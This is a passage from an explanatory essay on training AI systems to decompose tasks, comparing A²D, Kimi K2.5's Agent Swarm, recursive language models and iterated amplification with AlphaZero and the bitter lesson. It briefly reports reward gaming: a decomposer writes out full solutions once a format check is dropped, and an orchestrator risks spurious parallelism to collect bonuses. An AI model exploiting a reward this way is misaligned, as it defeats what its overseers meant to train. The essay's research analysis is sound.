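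The reasoner doesn't have to answer the subquestions, and any answers it gives to them aren't scored. The subquestions serve as hints, and some are very vague. In one problem, 28 of the 50 students in a class take part in a mathematics competition, 21 are in the science club and six do neither. The reasoner must find how many do both. The decomposer writes two subquestions, one about how to apply set theory to the information and one about how to set up equations relating the groups. Neither includes the fact that 44 students do at least one activity, or that 28 + 21 − 44 gives the answer, 5.

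Chen and colleagues also tried a reward that omitted the format check and based credit on a single attempt. The decomposer then wrote out the whole solution, including the answer, instead of decomposing the problem. They found that such detailed hints suit a reasoner with only one attempt, while vaguer hints work better when it has several attempts and needs only one to succeed.

Training made the hints more useful. Given several attempts at each problem on four benchmarks, a model solved 38.2 per cent with A²D's hints, 35.3 per cent with hints from the decomposer that wrote out solutions, and 34.2 per cent with hints from an untrained decomposer. However, the reward doesn't compare attempts with hints to attempts without them, so a useless hint still earns 1 on a problem the reasoner could already solve.

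A²D then trains the reasoner so that it can work without the decomposer after training. While training the reasoner on a set of problems, A²D finds those it usually gets wrong and has it try them again with the subquestions. A²D keeps some of the correct solutions and trains the reasoner to write them from the original problem alone.

Removing the hints during this last step raised average accuracy on four benchmarks to 35.4 per cent, from 31.0 per cent when they stayed in place. Accuracy with no subquestions was 30.4 per cent. On the full set of eight benchmarks, the main model reached 26.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Three other models gained only about one point each.

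Chen and colleagues noticed that some guided solutions reached the right answer but overlooked cases that the hints hadn't mentioned, so a correct answer doesn't show that the task was split completely. Training on these solutions directly could teach the reasoner to be careless, so the researchers used separate prompts to keep this training somewhat apart from the rest.

### Parallel delegation in a commercial model

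Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to teach a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters, to delegate. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which a main agent, the orchestrator, creates sub-agents and gives them tasks to do at the same time. According to Kimi's launch page, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents without predefined roles over as many as 1,500 steps. Moonshot has since released a larger successor, Kimi K3.

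Moonshot's researchers train only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are earlier versions of the model, frozen during training, and the orchestrator treats their replies like results from any other tool. The researchers chose this design because a wrong final answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent failed, and because training everyone at once was likely to be unstable. Decugis and colleagues found the same kind of instability when they trained both copies of their model together and the outputs lost their variety. RAO does train parents and children together, but it scores each agent separately.

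The orchestrator's reward has three parts: one for the quality of the final result, one for creating sub-agents, and one for the share of subtasks that sub-agents finish. The second part is meant to prevent what the report calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. But rewarding the creation of sub-agents encourages "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. The third part is meant to prevent that. The second and third parts shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final result is rewarded.

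A time limit also shapes how the orchestrator splits tasks. The system measures time in *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents, which need four, six and ten steps. The total is 21 steps, but only 11 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two of five steps would reduce that to seven, while splitting the shortest would save nothing. This gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work evenly, even if the subject divides more naturally in another way. Researchers also encouraged splitting by writing prompts that are hard to finish within the limit one step at a time, such as searches across many independent sources, though the prompts never told the model to delegate.

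Agent Swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a difficult web-research benchmark, while the same model working alone scored 60.6. Much of that gap probably comes from limited memory, because a single agent that cleared its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9 per cent, 3.5 points below Agent Swarm. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from different places, delegation raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and made the work up to 4.5 times faster. On the company's own benchmark, whose tasks were designed to suit parallel work, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3.

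### How close are these methods to iterated amplification?

All these systems split tasks and combine the results, as iterated amplification does, but they differ in what they train and what they keep afterwards.

| Method | What decides whether a split was good | Who judges the subtasks | What runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification, 2018 | Agreement with H | H, by using the answers | One call to X |
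| RAO | The parent's success, sometimes also the children's | A program or language model | The tree |
| SERA | The parent's score, and leaf coverage in solved tasks | The model's own rubrics, trained on outside verdicts | The tree |
| DecompRL | Tests of complete programs | Nobody directly | A split, many functions and their combinations |
| A²D | Whether the reasoner finds a correct answer | Nobody | One call to the reasoner |
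| Kimi K2.5 | The final result, with temporary bonuses | A count of finished subtasks | The orchestrator and its sub-agents |

Of the five newer methods, only A²D distils the benefit of decomposition into a single call, but it differs from amplification in three ways. In amplification, separate copies of X answer the subquestions, while A²D's reasoner reads the subquestions as hints and writes one continuous solution. The reasoner also learns to write out its reasoning, whereas X in 2018 learned to give only the answer. Finally, A²D trains its decomposer once and doesn't use the improved reasoner to train a better one on harder problems. Amplification was supposed to use that repetition to go beyond what any single round could achieve.

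Decugis and colleagues suggest distilling DecompRL's solutions into an ordinary model but have not done it. RAO, SERA and Agent Swarm keep the tree because each child starts with an empty context, so the system can handle more text than one copy could read, and because independent subtasks can run in parallel. Distilling the tree into one call would give up both advantages, along with the written record of every subtask.

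The five newer methods don't use human judgments of whether a split was good. People choose the tasks, the reward formulas and the instructions for the judges, but rewards determine which splits are reinforced. Unlike iterated amplification, the newer methods depend on an external measure of success. This protects them from the model that answers "yes" to everything, since a program or answer key would mark most of its final answers wrong. But the protection extends only to what the final check measures. If two ways of splitting a task lead to equally high scores, the reward can't favour the one a person would prefer, and for a question such as which transit system a city should build, there may be no final check.

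People could supply the outside verdicts that SERA's rubric training already depends on. In the cooking game, a language model gave about 36,000 of these verdicts, each of which required reading roughly 3,500 tokens. A person might need ten minutes for each, so replacing the judge with people would take about 6,000 hours, or three working years, which is a lot of work but feasible. Their verdicts would train the model on whether people think a child completed its subtask, but SERA would still count leaves to judge whether the subtask was the right one to set.

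## Do learned decompositions outperform those people write, and do they look different?

Nobody appears to have tested a learned decomposition against one that a person wrote carefully, on the same tasks and with the same model answering the subquestions. The nearest comparisons give mixed results. Models that choose their own splits do much better on long inputs than models that can't split, and they beat some simple fixed procedures. But on one set of reasoning problems, a model scored 15 points higher when researchers gave it instructions for splitting each problem than when it chose its own splits.

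Most of the decompositions that models choose look like ones people would write, such as labelling every item in a list and then counting the labels. The main difference is that a model may call itself hundreds of times and then needlessly repeat the whole task.

### Procedures that people wrote

OpenAI used a fixed decomposition to summarise whole books. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a form of iterated amplification that starts training from the smallest tasks. The model summarises short passages, then repeatedly summarises groups of those summaries until only one is left. For a novel cut into 100 passages, with summaries grouped in tens, the model would write 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 summaries.

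This split also makes the work easier to judge. OpenAI pointed out that a person can check a higher-level summary against the shorter ones below it instead of reading the whole book. KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021) reproduces ratings from OpenAI's announcement. People who had read the book gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the average score for a human-written summary, in 5 per cent of cases, and 5 out of 7 in 15 per cent. These ratings don't show how much of the gap between the model's summaries and human ones came from the split and how much from the model, a version of GPT-3.

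In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought have people revise the decomposition as they go. A developer starts with a simple procedure and runs it on questions with known answers. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through the record of calls to find the step that failed, then repairs it. For example, to find out what placebo a medical trial used, a model might first pick the most relevant section of the paper and then describe the placebo. If it picks the right section but describes the placebo incorrectly, the developer might add a step to list the paper's experiments and ask about each one separately.

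| Task | Less divided procedure | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judge how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These scores come from questions the developers held back for testing. Reppert and colleagues think most of their splits helped by letting the model make better use of long texts.

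People wrote these procedures, but they kept the changes that produced more correct answers. Selecting changes this way does by hand what outcome training does with rewards, and it also requires known correct answers. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to overtake methods like theirs unless somebody built better tools for supervising individual steps. The reward-trained systems of 2026 are the kind of competitor they expected, but published results mostly compare those systems with single agents and with each other.

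### A million moves without a mistake

Fixed procedures can still do very well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. This puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly. Leading models of the time, working alone, rarely got past five or six disks.

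Each call to a model makes just one move. The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. It also discards badly formatted replies, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have made other mistakes. If each call is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the vote picks the right move with this probability:

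1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If each call is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a run of 100 moves without voting would succeed 37 per cent of the time. With k = 3, the whole run of a million moves would succeed about 34 per cent of the time, and with k = 4 about 99 per cent. Using k = 4 would take at least four calls for every move, or more than four million in total.

The fixed split makes this voting possible by giving every copy the same small question, so the system can compare replies directly. If each copy created its own subtasks, the system might have nothing to compare until the final answer.

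Meyerson and colleagues defined what counts as a step in advance and left open how a system could find good decompositions automatically. They acknowledged that a short program can solve the puzzle. Their result shows how reliably fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering can carry out a good decomposition that someone else has supplied.

### Reading a prompt through code

Recursive language models choose the split themselves. Zhang and colleagues store the prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of feeding it all to the model. A run goes like this:

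1. The model sees the length of the prompt, a short excerpt from it and instructions for reading more.
2. It writes code that searches the prompt or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on any piece and store the reply in another variable.
4. The model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
5. It finishes by returning some text or the contents of a variable.

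A few lines of code can start thousands of these calls by putting them in a loop. A model that had to write out every request separately would soon reach its length limit.

The researchers tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One of their benchmarks, OOLONG, consists of long lists of general-knowledge questions. A typical task is to determine whether questions about places outnumber questions about people, which requires reading almost every line. OOLONG-Pairs uses similar lists but asks for every pair of users who meet some condition.

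*Recursion depth* is the number of levels of calls below the main model. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also write code and call other models.

| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Questions about code | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
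| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 88.0 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 91.3 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 92.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on web research because the 1,000 documents did not fit in its context window. The 12-point gain at depth 1 on OOLONG amounts to about six of its 50 tasks. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 tasks.

### How much of the gain comes from recursion?

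The scores at depth 0 separate the benefit of code from the benefit of sub-calls. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 gained 43.8 points at depth 0 and 57.9 at depth 1. Code is well suited to this benchmark. In one task, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A loop can list them instantly, while a model writing them out without code is likely to miss some.

On OOLONG, using code alone lowered the score by 8 points, and adding sub-calls then raised it by 20. Deciding whether a question is about a place or a person takes some understanding of language, and without sub-calls a model may fall back on searching for keywords.

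Greater depth helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs. For Qwen3-Coder, increasing the depth from 1 to 3 raised the web-research score from 44.7 to 68.7 but lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 32.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding errors, which spread when the sub-calls also have to write code.

They also tested a fixed procedure called compaction, which summarises the text so far whenever the context fills up. Compaction scored 46.0 on OOLONG and 70.5 on web research, about 10 and 21 points below the recursive model at depth 1. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1. This is the study's closest comparison between a model's own splits and a procedure that people wrote, but compaction is a weak baseline because it discards details and these tasks depend on them. A person asked to write a procedure for OOLONG would probably have the model label each question and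 then count the labels, as the recursive model often does.

### Telling the model how to split

The most direct evidence on whether a person or the model should choose how to split a task comes from LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 was tested on these problems with and without recursion, and with and without hints about decomposition.

| System | No hints | With hints |
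|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with recursion | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Recursion raised the score by 12 points when the model chose its own approach, and the hints added another 15. Without recursion, similar hints lowered the score by 10 points, apparently because trying to follow them in a single line of reasoning confused the model.

Mathematics did not fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 26 alone and 6 with recursion. The hints raised its score with recursion to 32, but the best score, 37, came with hints and no recursion.

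The hints tell the model to do none of the mathematics itself. It must first have one call map the problem as a network of smaller questions, then send each question to a separate call and check every answer before using it elsewhere. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from the checking rather than the way the problem is split. GPT-5.2 had also not been trained for this kind of recursion, so the result doesn't show that people's instructions would beat a decomposition learned through training.

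Even without these hints, GPT-5's standard instructions include worked examples that go through a book section by section, cut a long text into ten equal pieces, or split a document at its headings. Varying these examples on OOLONG changed both the model's first split and its final score. Even examples unrelated to the task helped a great deal. Models often recovered from a bad first split, but those that started with a good one tended to get better results.

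Small changes to the instructions can matter too. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning about the cost to its prompt. This makes it hard to tell how much of a decomposition comes from the model and how much from the person who wrote the prompt.

### What the splits look like

Some of the recorded runs resemble the work of a competent researcher. In one, GPT-5 had to search 1,000 documents for the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. The question didn't include the name of the stew or the town. GPT-5 generated some likely names of Philippine dishes and places, searched for them, and found a promising article. It used one sub-call to read the article and two more to check the details, then gave the right name, at a total cost of about eight cents.

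Given 3,182 questions to classify, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made a separate call for every line. GPT-5 typically made around ten calls for a simple task of this kind, while Qwen3-Coder made hundreds or thousands. A person would recognise the plan but would be unlikely to give each line to a new reader.

In another run, Qwen3-Coder split the task sensibly. It labelled a list of questions in batches of 100, used code to work out which pairs of users qualified, and stored the result in a variable. It then repeated the process five times. Finally, instead of returning the stored result, it wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

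Zhang and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

### What training adds

The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work recursively. They collected 2,250 runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder, removed those that scored zero or ended after one turn, and trained the small model on the roughly 1,000 that remained. Its scores on the four main benchmarks rose by a median of 28 per cent, although the training tasks did not come from those benchmarks. It also ran more than three times faster.

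The small model learned by imitating another model, Qwen3-Coder, rather than people. Part of the improvement came from avoiding simple mistakes. Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for submitting an answer in 16 per cent of the collected turns, and a program corrected such errors before training. The small model may therefore have learned as much about operating the system as about dividing up tasks.

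In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (November 2026) compared training with and without recursion. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, then tested it on much longer ones. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what it sees and which tools it can use. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

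| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, untrained | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Model alone, trained | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Code without sub-calls, trained | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Recursive, untrained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Recursive, trained | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

GraphWalks consists of questions about networks of links, which code can answer without help from another model. On OOLONG-Pairs, training alone raised the score by 0.04, recursion alone lowered it by 0.06, and the two together raised it by 0.51. Dividing that gain between training and recursion makes little sense, because neither had much effect on this benchmark without the other.

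The trained model's decomposition of OOLONG is short and easy to recognise. It splits the list into batches of 20, uses a sub-call to label each batch, and counts the labels. In one pair of runs, a list of 787 questions took 41 sub-calls and a list of 6,374 took 321. The program stayed the same and its loop ran more times, which helps explain why training on short lists carried over to long ones.

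### Rewards against prescribed programs

Training doesn't always lead to more delegation. On a harder set of eight benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter model made sub-calls in 50 per cent of runs before reinforcement learning and 36 per cent after, while its average score rose from 15.3 to 22.3. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 214 sub-calls per run after training, up from 87, but almost all of the increase came from one benchmark, and it delegated in about the same share of runs as before.

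Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then tried prescribing the decomposition. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, sample tasks from each of the eight benchmarks. Claude drafted a program for splitting each kind of task and built artificial tasks that the same program could solve. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.8-27B on successful runs that followed these programs, and another with rewards on the same artificial tasks, leaving the second to find its own approach.

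| Qwen3.8-27B | Average score | Runs with sub-calls | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 43% | 18.4 |
| Trained with rewards | 52.9 | 45% | 16.1 |
| Trained on prescribed programs | 58.5 | 97% | 6.5 |

The two models were trained on the same kinds of task but behaved very differently. The one trained on prescribed programs had the higher average score, though each model scored higher on four of the eight benchmarks. The reward-trained model led by at most about six points, while the other led by 22 points on one benchmark and 19 on another.

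This comparison does not directly test human against learned decomposition, because a language model wrote the programs. It does suggest that reinforcement learning can miss useful splits that a more capable planner would have found.

The artificial tasks also closely resembled some of the tests. On four benchmarks, nearly every test question shared a run of at least 13 words with a training question, because both used the same templates. On those four, the model trained on programs scored 13 to 31 points higher than the untrained model. On the three benchmarks with no such overlap, it gained five points, two points and almost nothing. The documents were different, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but some of the gain may come from practising similar questions.

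### Teaching a model to hand over the next task

In the same study, the researchers also directly taught the model a recursion pattern, which was to solve the first task in a chain and hand the rest to a fresh copy. Each chain had four tasks, and the model had to solve each one to unlock the next. The researchers used only tasks that the program-trained model, RLM-27B, could usually solve separately.

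To create training examples, RLM-27B solved chains of simple artificial tasks. A script then added the turns in which the model handed over the next task and submitted its answer. The study compares three versions of RLM-27B on 2,000 chains: one that could not hand over tasks, one given a tool for doing so and a written hint about using it, and one trained on the examples. The last column shows how often each version finished a chain once it had solved the first task.

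| Version | Solved the first task | Solved all four | Solved all four after solving the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 95.7% | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Handover with a hint | 83.2% | 47.2% | 56.8% |
| Handover with training | 94.3% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab conclude that the hint made performance worse. The breakdown shows that most of the drop occurred on the first task, which the model solved before handing anything over. After that, the version with the hint did about as well as the version that kept all four tasks in one context. The long instructions may have distracted the model from the first task.

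Training improved performance on the later tasks, where a fresh context should help most. But the study did not include a model trained on similar chains in a single context, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 22-point gain came from recursion and how much from practice with chains and the unlocking tool.

The benefit also depended on the model. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent. That model could solve the separate tasks only 58 per cent of the time, and handing a task to a fresh copy doesn't help much if the copy can't do it. It also had only 20 turns for each task after training, whereas before it could divide 80 turns among the four tasks in any proportion.

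The tasks in this experiment came already separated, and a script supplied the handover, so RLM-27B did not discover a way to divide the work. The result is closer to the 2018 experiments, in which H' learned to copy a hand-written rule, than to a model finding its own decomposition.

### Measuring the distance from human splits

None of these studies measures how far a model's decompositions are from those that people would write. The November 2026 study does compare records of runs, but only with other runs by the same model. For each long test task, it finds the most similar run from training by comparing how often each word appears:

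similarity = sum of the smaller counts ÷ sum of the larger counts

If "label" appears three times in one record and once in another, and "count" appears once in each, the similarity is (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5, regardless of word order.

High similarity doesn't guarantee that a strategy still works. With a different harness, Pi, a test run on OOLONG was 0.92 similar to a training run, but the training run scored 1 and the test run scored 0. The recursive model's runs with 41 and 321 sub-calls were only 0.60 similar, yet both were correct. A measure based on words would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model divides tasks as people do.

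A better measure would start with several people splitting the same tasks independently, because people also differ from one another. Suppose two transit planners share 60 per cent of their subquestions on average, while a model shares 45 per cent with a typical planner. The model's overlap with a planner would then be 15 points lower than the overlap between two planners, which is much less alarming than the 55 per cent of subquestions it doesn't share.

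The people would need the same tools and limits as the model, because someone who can consult a thousand assistants may sensibly divide a job in a way that would make no sense in an office. They should also write their decompositions without seeing the model's, which might influence theirs.

Judges would then have to match subquestions by meaning and compare which answers each one depends on, what information it receives and how the answers are combined. Changing a batch size from 20 to 25 would usually be unimportant, but leaving out the question about passengers would be a serious difference even if every other subquestion matched.

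To compare performance as well, researchers could have one model answer the subquestions in both the human and the learned decompositions and combine the answers in the same way. Combining answers is a separate source of error. In earlier work that Reppert and colleagues review, models gave the wrong final answer to about 40 per cent of the questions for which they had answered every subquestion correctly.

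Repeating the measurement at several points during training would show whether the model's splits were drifting away from people's. The human splits could be collected once and reused each time. With 100 tasks, five people per task and half an hour per split, collecting them would take 250 person-hours.

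## Does a learned decomposition escape the bitter lesson?

A learned decomposition escapes the bitter lesson only in part. A trained system can divide tasks in ways people usually don't, but it still needs a standard for good answers. The rules provide one in chess and Go. Iterated amplification relies on the overseer H to judge answers, so a developer who gives H's work to a trained model also needs a new way to judge them.

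### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which makes their own knowledge of a subject look like the best way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and soon after a typical project ends, far more of it is available. He gives four examples:

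| Field | What researchers built in | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Their understanding of the game's special structure | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge of the game, so that less search was needed | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
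| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks with very few built-in assumptions about images |

Sutton describes a recurring pattern in AI research. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach based on search and learning. He thinks these two methods can make use of almost any amount of computation. He accepts that using human knowledge need not conflict with using more computation, but says that in practice it does, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other.

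Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" and to leave discovery to the system.

### The objection to amplification

Applied to iterated amplification, the argument goes like this:

1. General methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a subject.
2. The way a person splits a task is knowledge of that kind.
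3. Iterated amplification trains the model X on answers that come from people's splits.
4. Those splits therefore limit how good X's answers can become, however much computation the developer adds.
5. Other developers can use general methods that have no such limit.
6. Systems trained by iterated amplification will therefore eventually fall behind.

The second premise is hard to deny when a programmer writes the rule for splitting tasks. Evans and colleagues expected a program for splitting school mathematics problems to resemble classical AI, the kind of hand-built system Sutton criticises.

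Long multiplication shows what such a rule can miss. The method taught in school finds 84 × 19 from four products of single digits: 8 × 1, 8 × 9, 4 × 1 and 4 × 9. In 1960, the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to use only three products:

- 8 × 1 = 8
- 4 × 9 = 36
- (8 + 4) × (1 + 9) = 120

Subtracting the first two products from the third leaves 76, so the answer is 800 + 760 + 36 = 1,596. The saving grows with the size of the numbers, because the same method can be applied to each smaller product. For two numbers with 1,024 digits, the school method takes about a million single-digit products, while Karatsuba's takes about 59,000.

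X could learn a shortcut like this, because it does not have to follow H's splits after distillation. But the fourth premise is about the quality of X's answers, not its speed. Both ways of multiplying give 1,596, whereas two ways of splitting a question about a transit system may lead to different recommendations, and X learns the one that H's split produced.

### The bootstrapping reply

A defender of amplification can reply that human splits only start the process. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random moves and surpassed the best chess programs without training on human games. H's first splits could be similarly crude, because they only have to help X improve a little. Each round then gives H better assistants, which can eventually suggest subquestions themselves.

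H may improve too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* criticises some methods of dividing work between people and models for assuming that people's competence is fixed, when it depends on practice and on the help they receive. A planner with good passenger forecasts from X can ask questions that would have been pointless a round earlier.

If H supervises every round, the limit is what HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could work out. That may go far beyond what people know today about splitting tasks. A person discovered Karatsuba's method, and a large enough group of copies might spend its first million steps looking for better ways to divide the problem. Humans would then contribute a general ability to investigate, which is close to what Sutton wants researchers to build in. No experiment has tested whether such a group would find better ways to divide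 problems.

### How expert iteration works

The comparison with AlphaZero depends on how AlphaZero improved. It belongs to a family of methods that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call *expert iteration*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns from a slow search procedure, the expert:

1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a collection of board positions.
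2. In each position, the expert searches for a good move, using the apprentice's suggestions to decide where to look.
3. A new apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice's suggestions, and the cycle repeats.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a search that simulated 10,000 games before each move. An apprentice trained to copy it won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When the search used the apprentice's suggestions, it beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. With twice as many simulations but no apprentice, it won only 56 per cent.

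The apprentice's advice counts most at the beginning of a search. Each move gets a bonus of

100 × (apprentice's probability for the move) ÷ (visits so far + 1)

A move with a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, which falls to 0.3 after 99 visits. By then, the search relies mainly on how often the move led to a win in simulated games. Poor predictions from the apprentice can therefore misdirect the search at first, but the results of the games will outweigh them.

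### What AlphaZero was given

AlphaZero uses a similar loop. Its network looks at a position and produces move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. During training, it ran 800 simulations before each move and then adjusted the network to reduce this penalty:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and π is the share of the search spent on each move. The first part trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to copy the search. A further small term, left out here, keeps the weights from growing too large.

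*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Stockfish relied on hand-designed measures such as pawn structure and king safety, and examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second because its network had learned which moves were worth considering.

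AlphaZero fits Sutton's pattern well, but it didn't improve its decomposition. It always split a position into the positions one legal move away. People wrote the search procedure, and training didn't change it. AlphaZero learned which branches to explore and how to judge positions without playing every game to the end.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the second term of AlphaZero's loss, since the model X trains to copy the amplified system. It has no counterpart to z, the game's outcome, and Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and expert iteration. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

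| | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What splits the problem | The list of legal moves | H, or a model of H |
| What works out each step | The exact rules of the game | X, which is still learning |
| What combines the results | A fixed search procedure | H, or a model of H |
| What shows that the answer was good | The result of the game | H's judgement |

Evans and colleagues describe their scheme as similar to AlphaZero, but with a learned model of human reasoning steps in place of the fixed game simulator. DeepMind's later program MuZero showed that a learned simulator can work. It learned its own model of each game and searched with that, but its training still used the real results. Evans and colleagues' scheme has no such result to train on, which is a bigger problem for the comparison than its lack of a fixed simulator.

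Paul Christiano discussed the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019, first posted in 2017). He described AlphaGo Zero's search as a way to improve a policy, and hoped to find other ways that would also keep the policy aligned with what people want. He wrote that a search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not keep it aligned, but that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might.

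Charlie Steiner, a reader, pointed out that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps the predictions tied to reality. Another reader, Gurkenglas, asked whether the same wasn't true of amplification, since the chain of consultations has to end with someone answering alone. Steiner replied that a simulated game has a winner even if both players move at random, and amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

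Gurkenglas was right about supervised amplification, where H's unaided answers determine all the others. But those answers reflect H's opinion rather than an outcome such as who won a game.

The difference matters most when the trained model makes errors. Alex Mennen's *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (2018) considers a Go network that gives high scores to some bad positions. The search will steer towards them, but it will also reveal that they lead to worse positions than the network predicted, and training will lower their scores. Mennen argues that amplification should work the same way, with the human overseer correcting errors from distillation. If a learned decomposer replaces the overseer, the scheme loses that correction, and AlphaZero's success no longer gives much reason to expect each round to improve on the last.

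### Self-improvement without an answer key

Several experiments have tested a simpler kind of bootstrapping, in which copies of a language model answer the same question and the model then trains to give the most common answer. This involves no decomposition, but it resembles amplification once H no longer takes part, because the model gets no outside feedback on which answers are right.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares self-training with training on the correct answers to mathematics problems. At first both methods improved the model at about the same rate, and at its best, self-training roughly doubled the original score. But on one set of problems the self-trained model's performance then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Stopping early prevents the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires a small set of correct answers.

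One round of this training can't make a single attempt more accurate than the majority vote was before the round, as *SeRL* (2025) points out. If the vote also becomes more accurate, the next round has a higher limit. Suppose a question has two possible answers, five copies vote on it, and after each round the model gives each answer as often as the vote would have chosen it:

| Chance of a correct answer at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
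|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

The model becomes more likely to give whichever answer it already gave most often. Its average score can rise for a while if it starts out right more often than wrong, even as it loses the ability to answer the other questions.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds a reward for answers whose reasoning differs from the rest. On competition problems kept out of training, this raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 4.6 per cent, with an earlier voting method, to 17.1 per cent. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct rose from 18.5 to 42.0 per cent. The method still cannot identify the correct answer when most copies are wrong.

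Models can sometimes improve without a vote or an answer key. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) let a model judge its own solutions to number puzzles and integration problems, and its performance improved. An integral is much easier to check than to find, because differentiating it should give back the original expression. This mathematical check needs no supplied answers, but there is no equivalent check for a transit plan.

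*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a model that also invents its own practice problems. The model improved at arithmetic, algebra and programming, but its developers still had to design the prompts by hand. They also warned that such models can reinforce their own errors.

These results are stronger evidence against unsupervised bootstrapping than against amplification as its designers intended it. In amplification, a subquestion can add information that another vote on the same question would not, and H can reject a popular answer.

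### The choice between reward and human judgement

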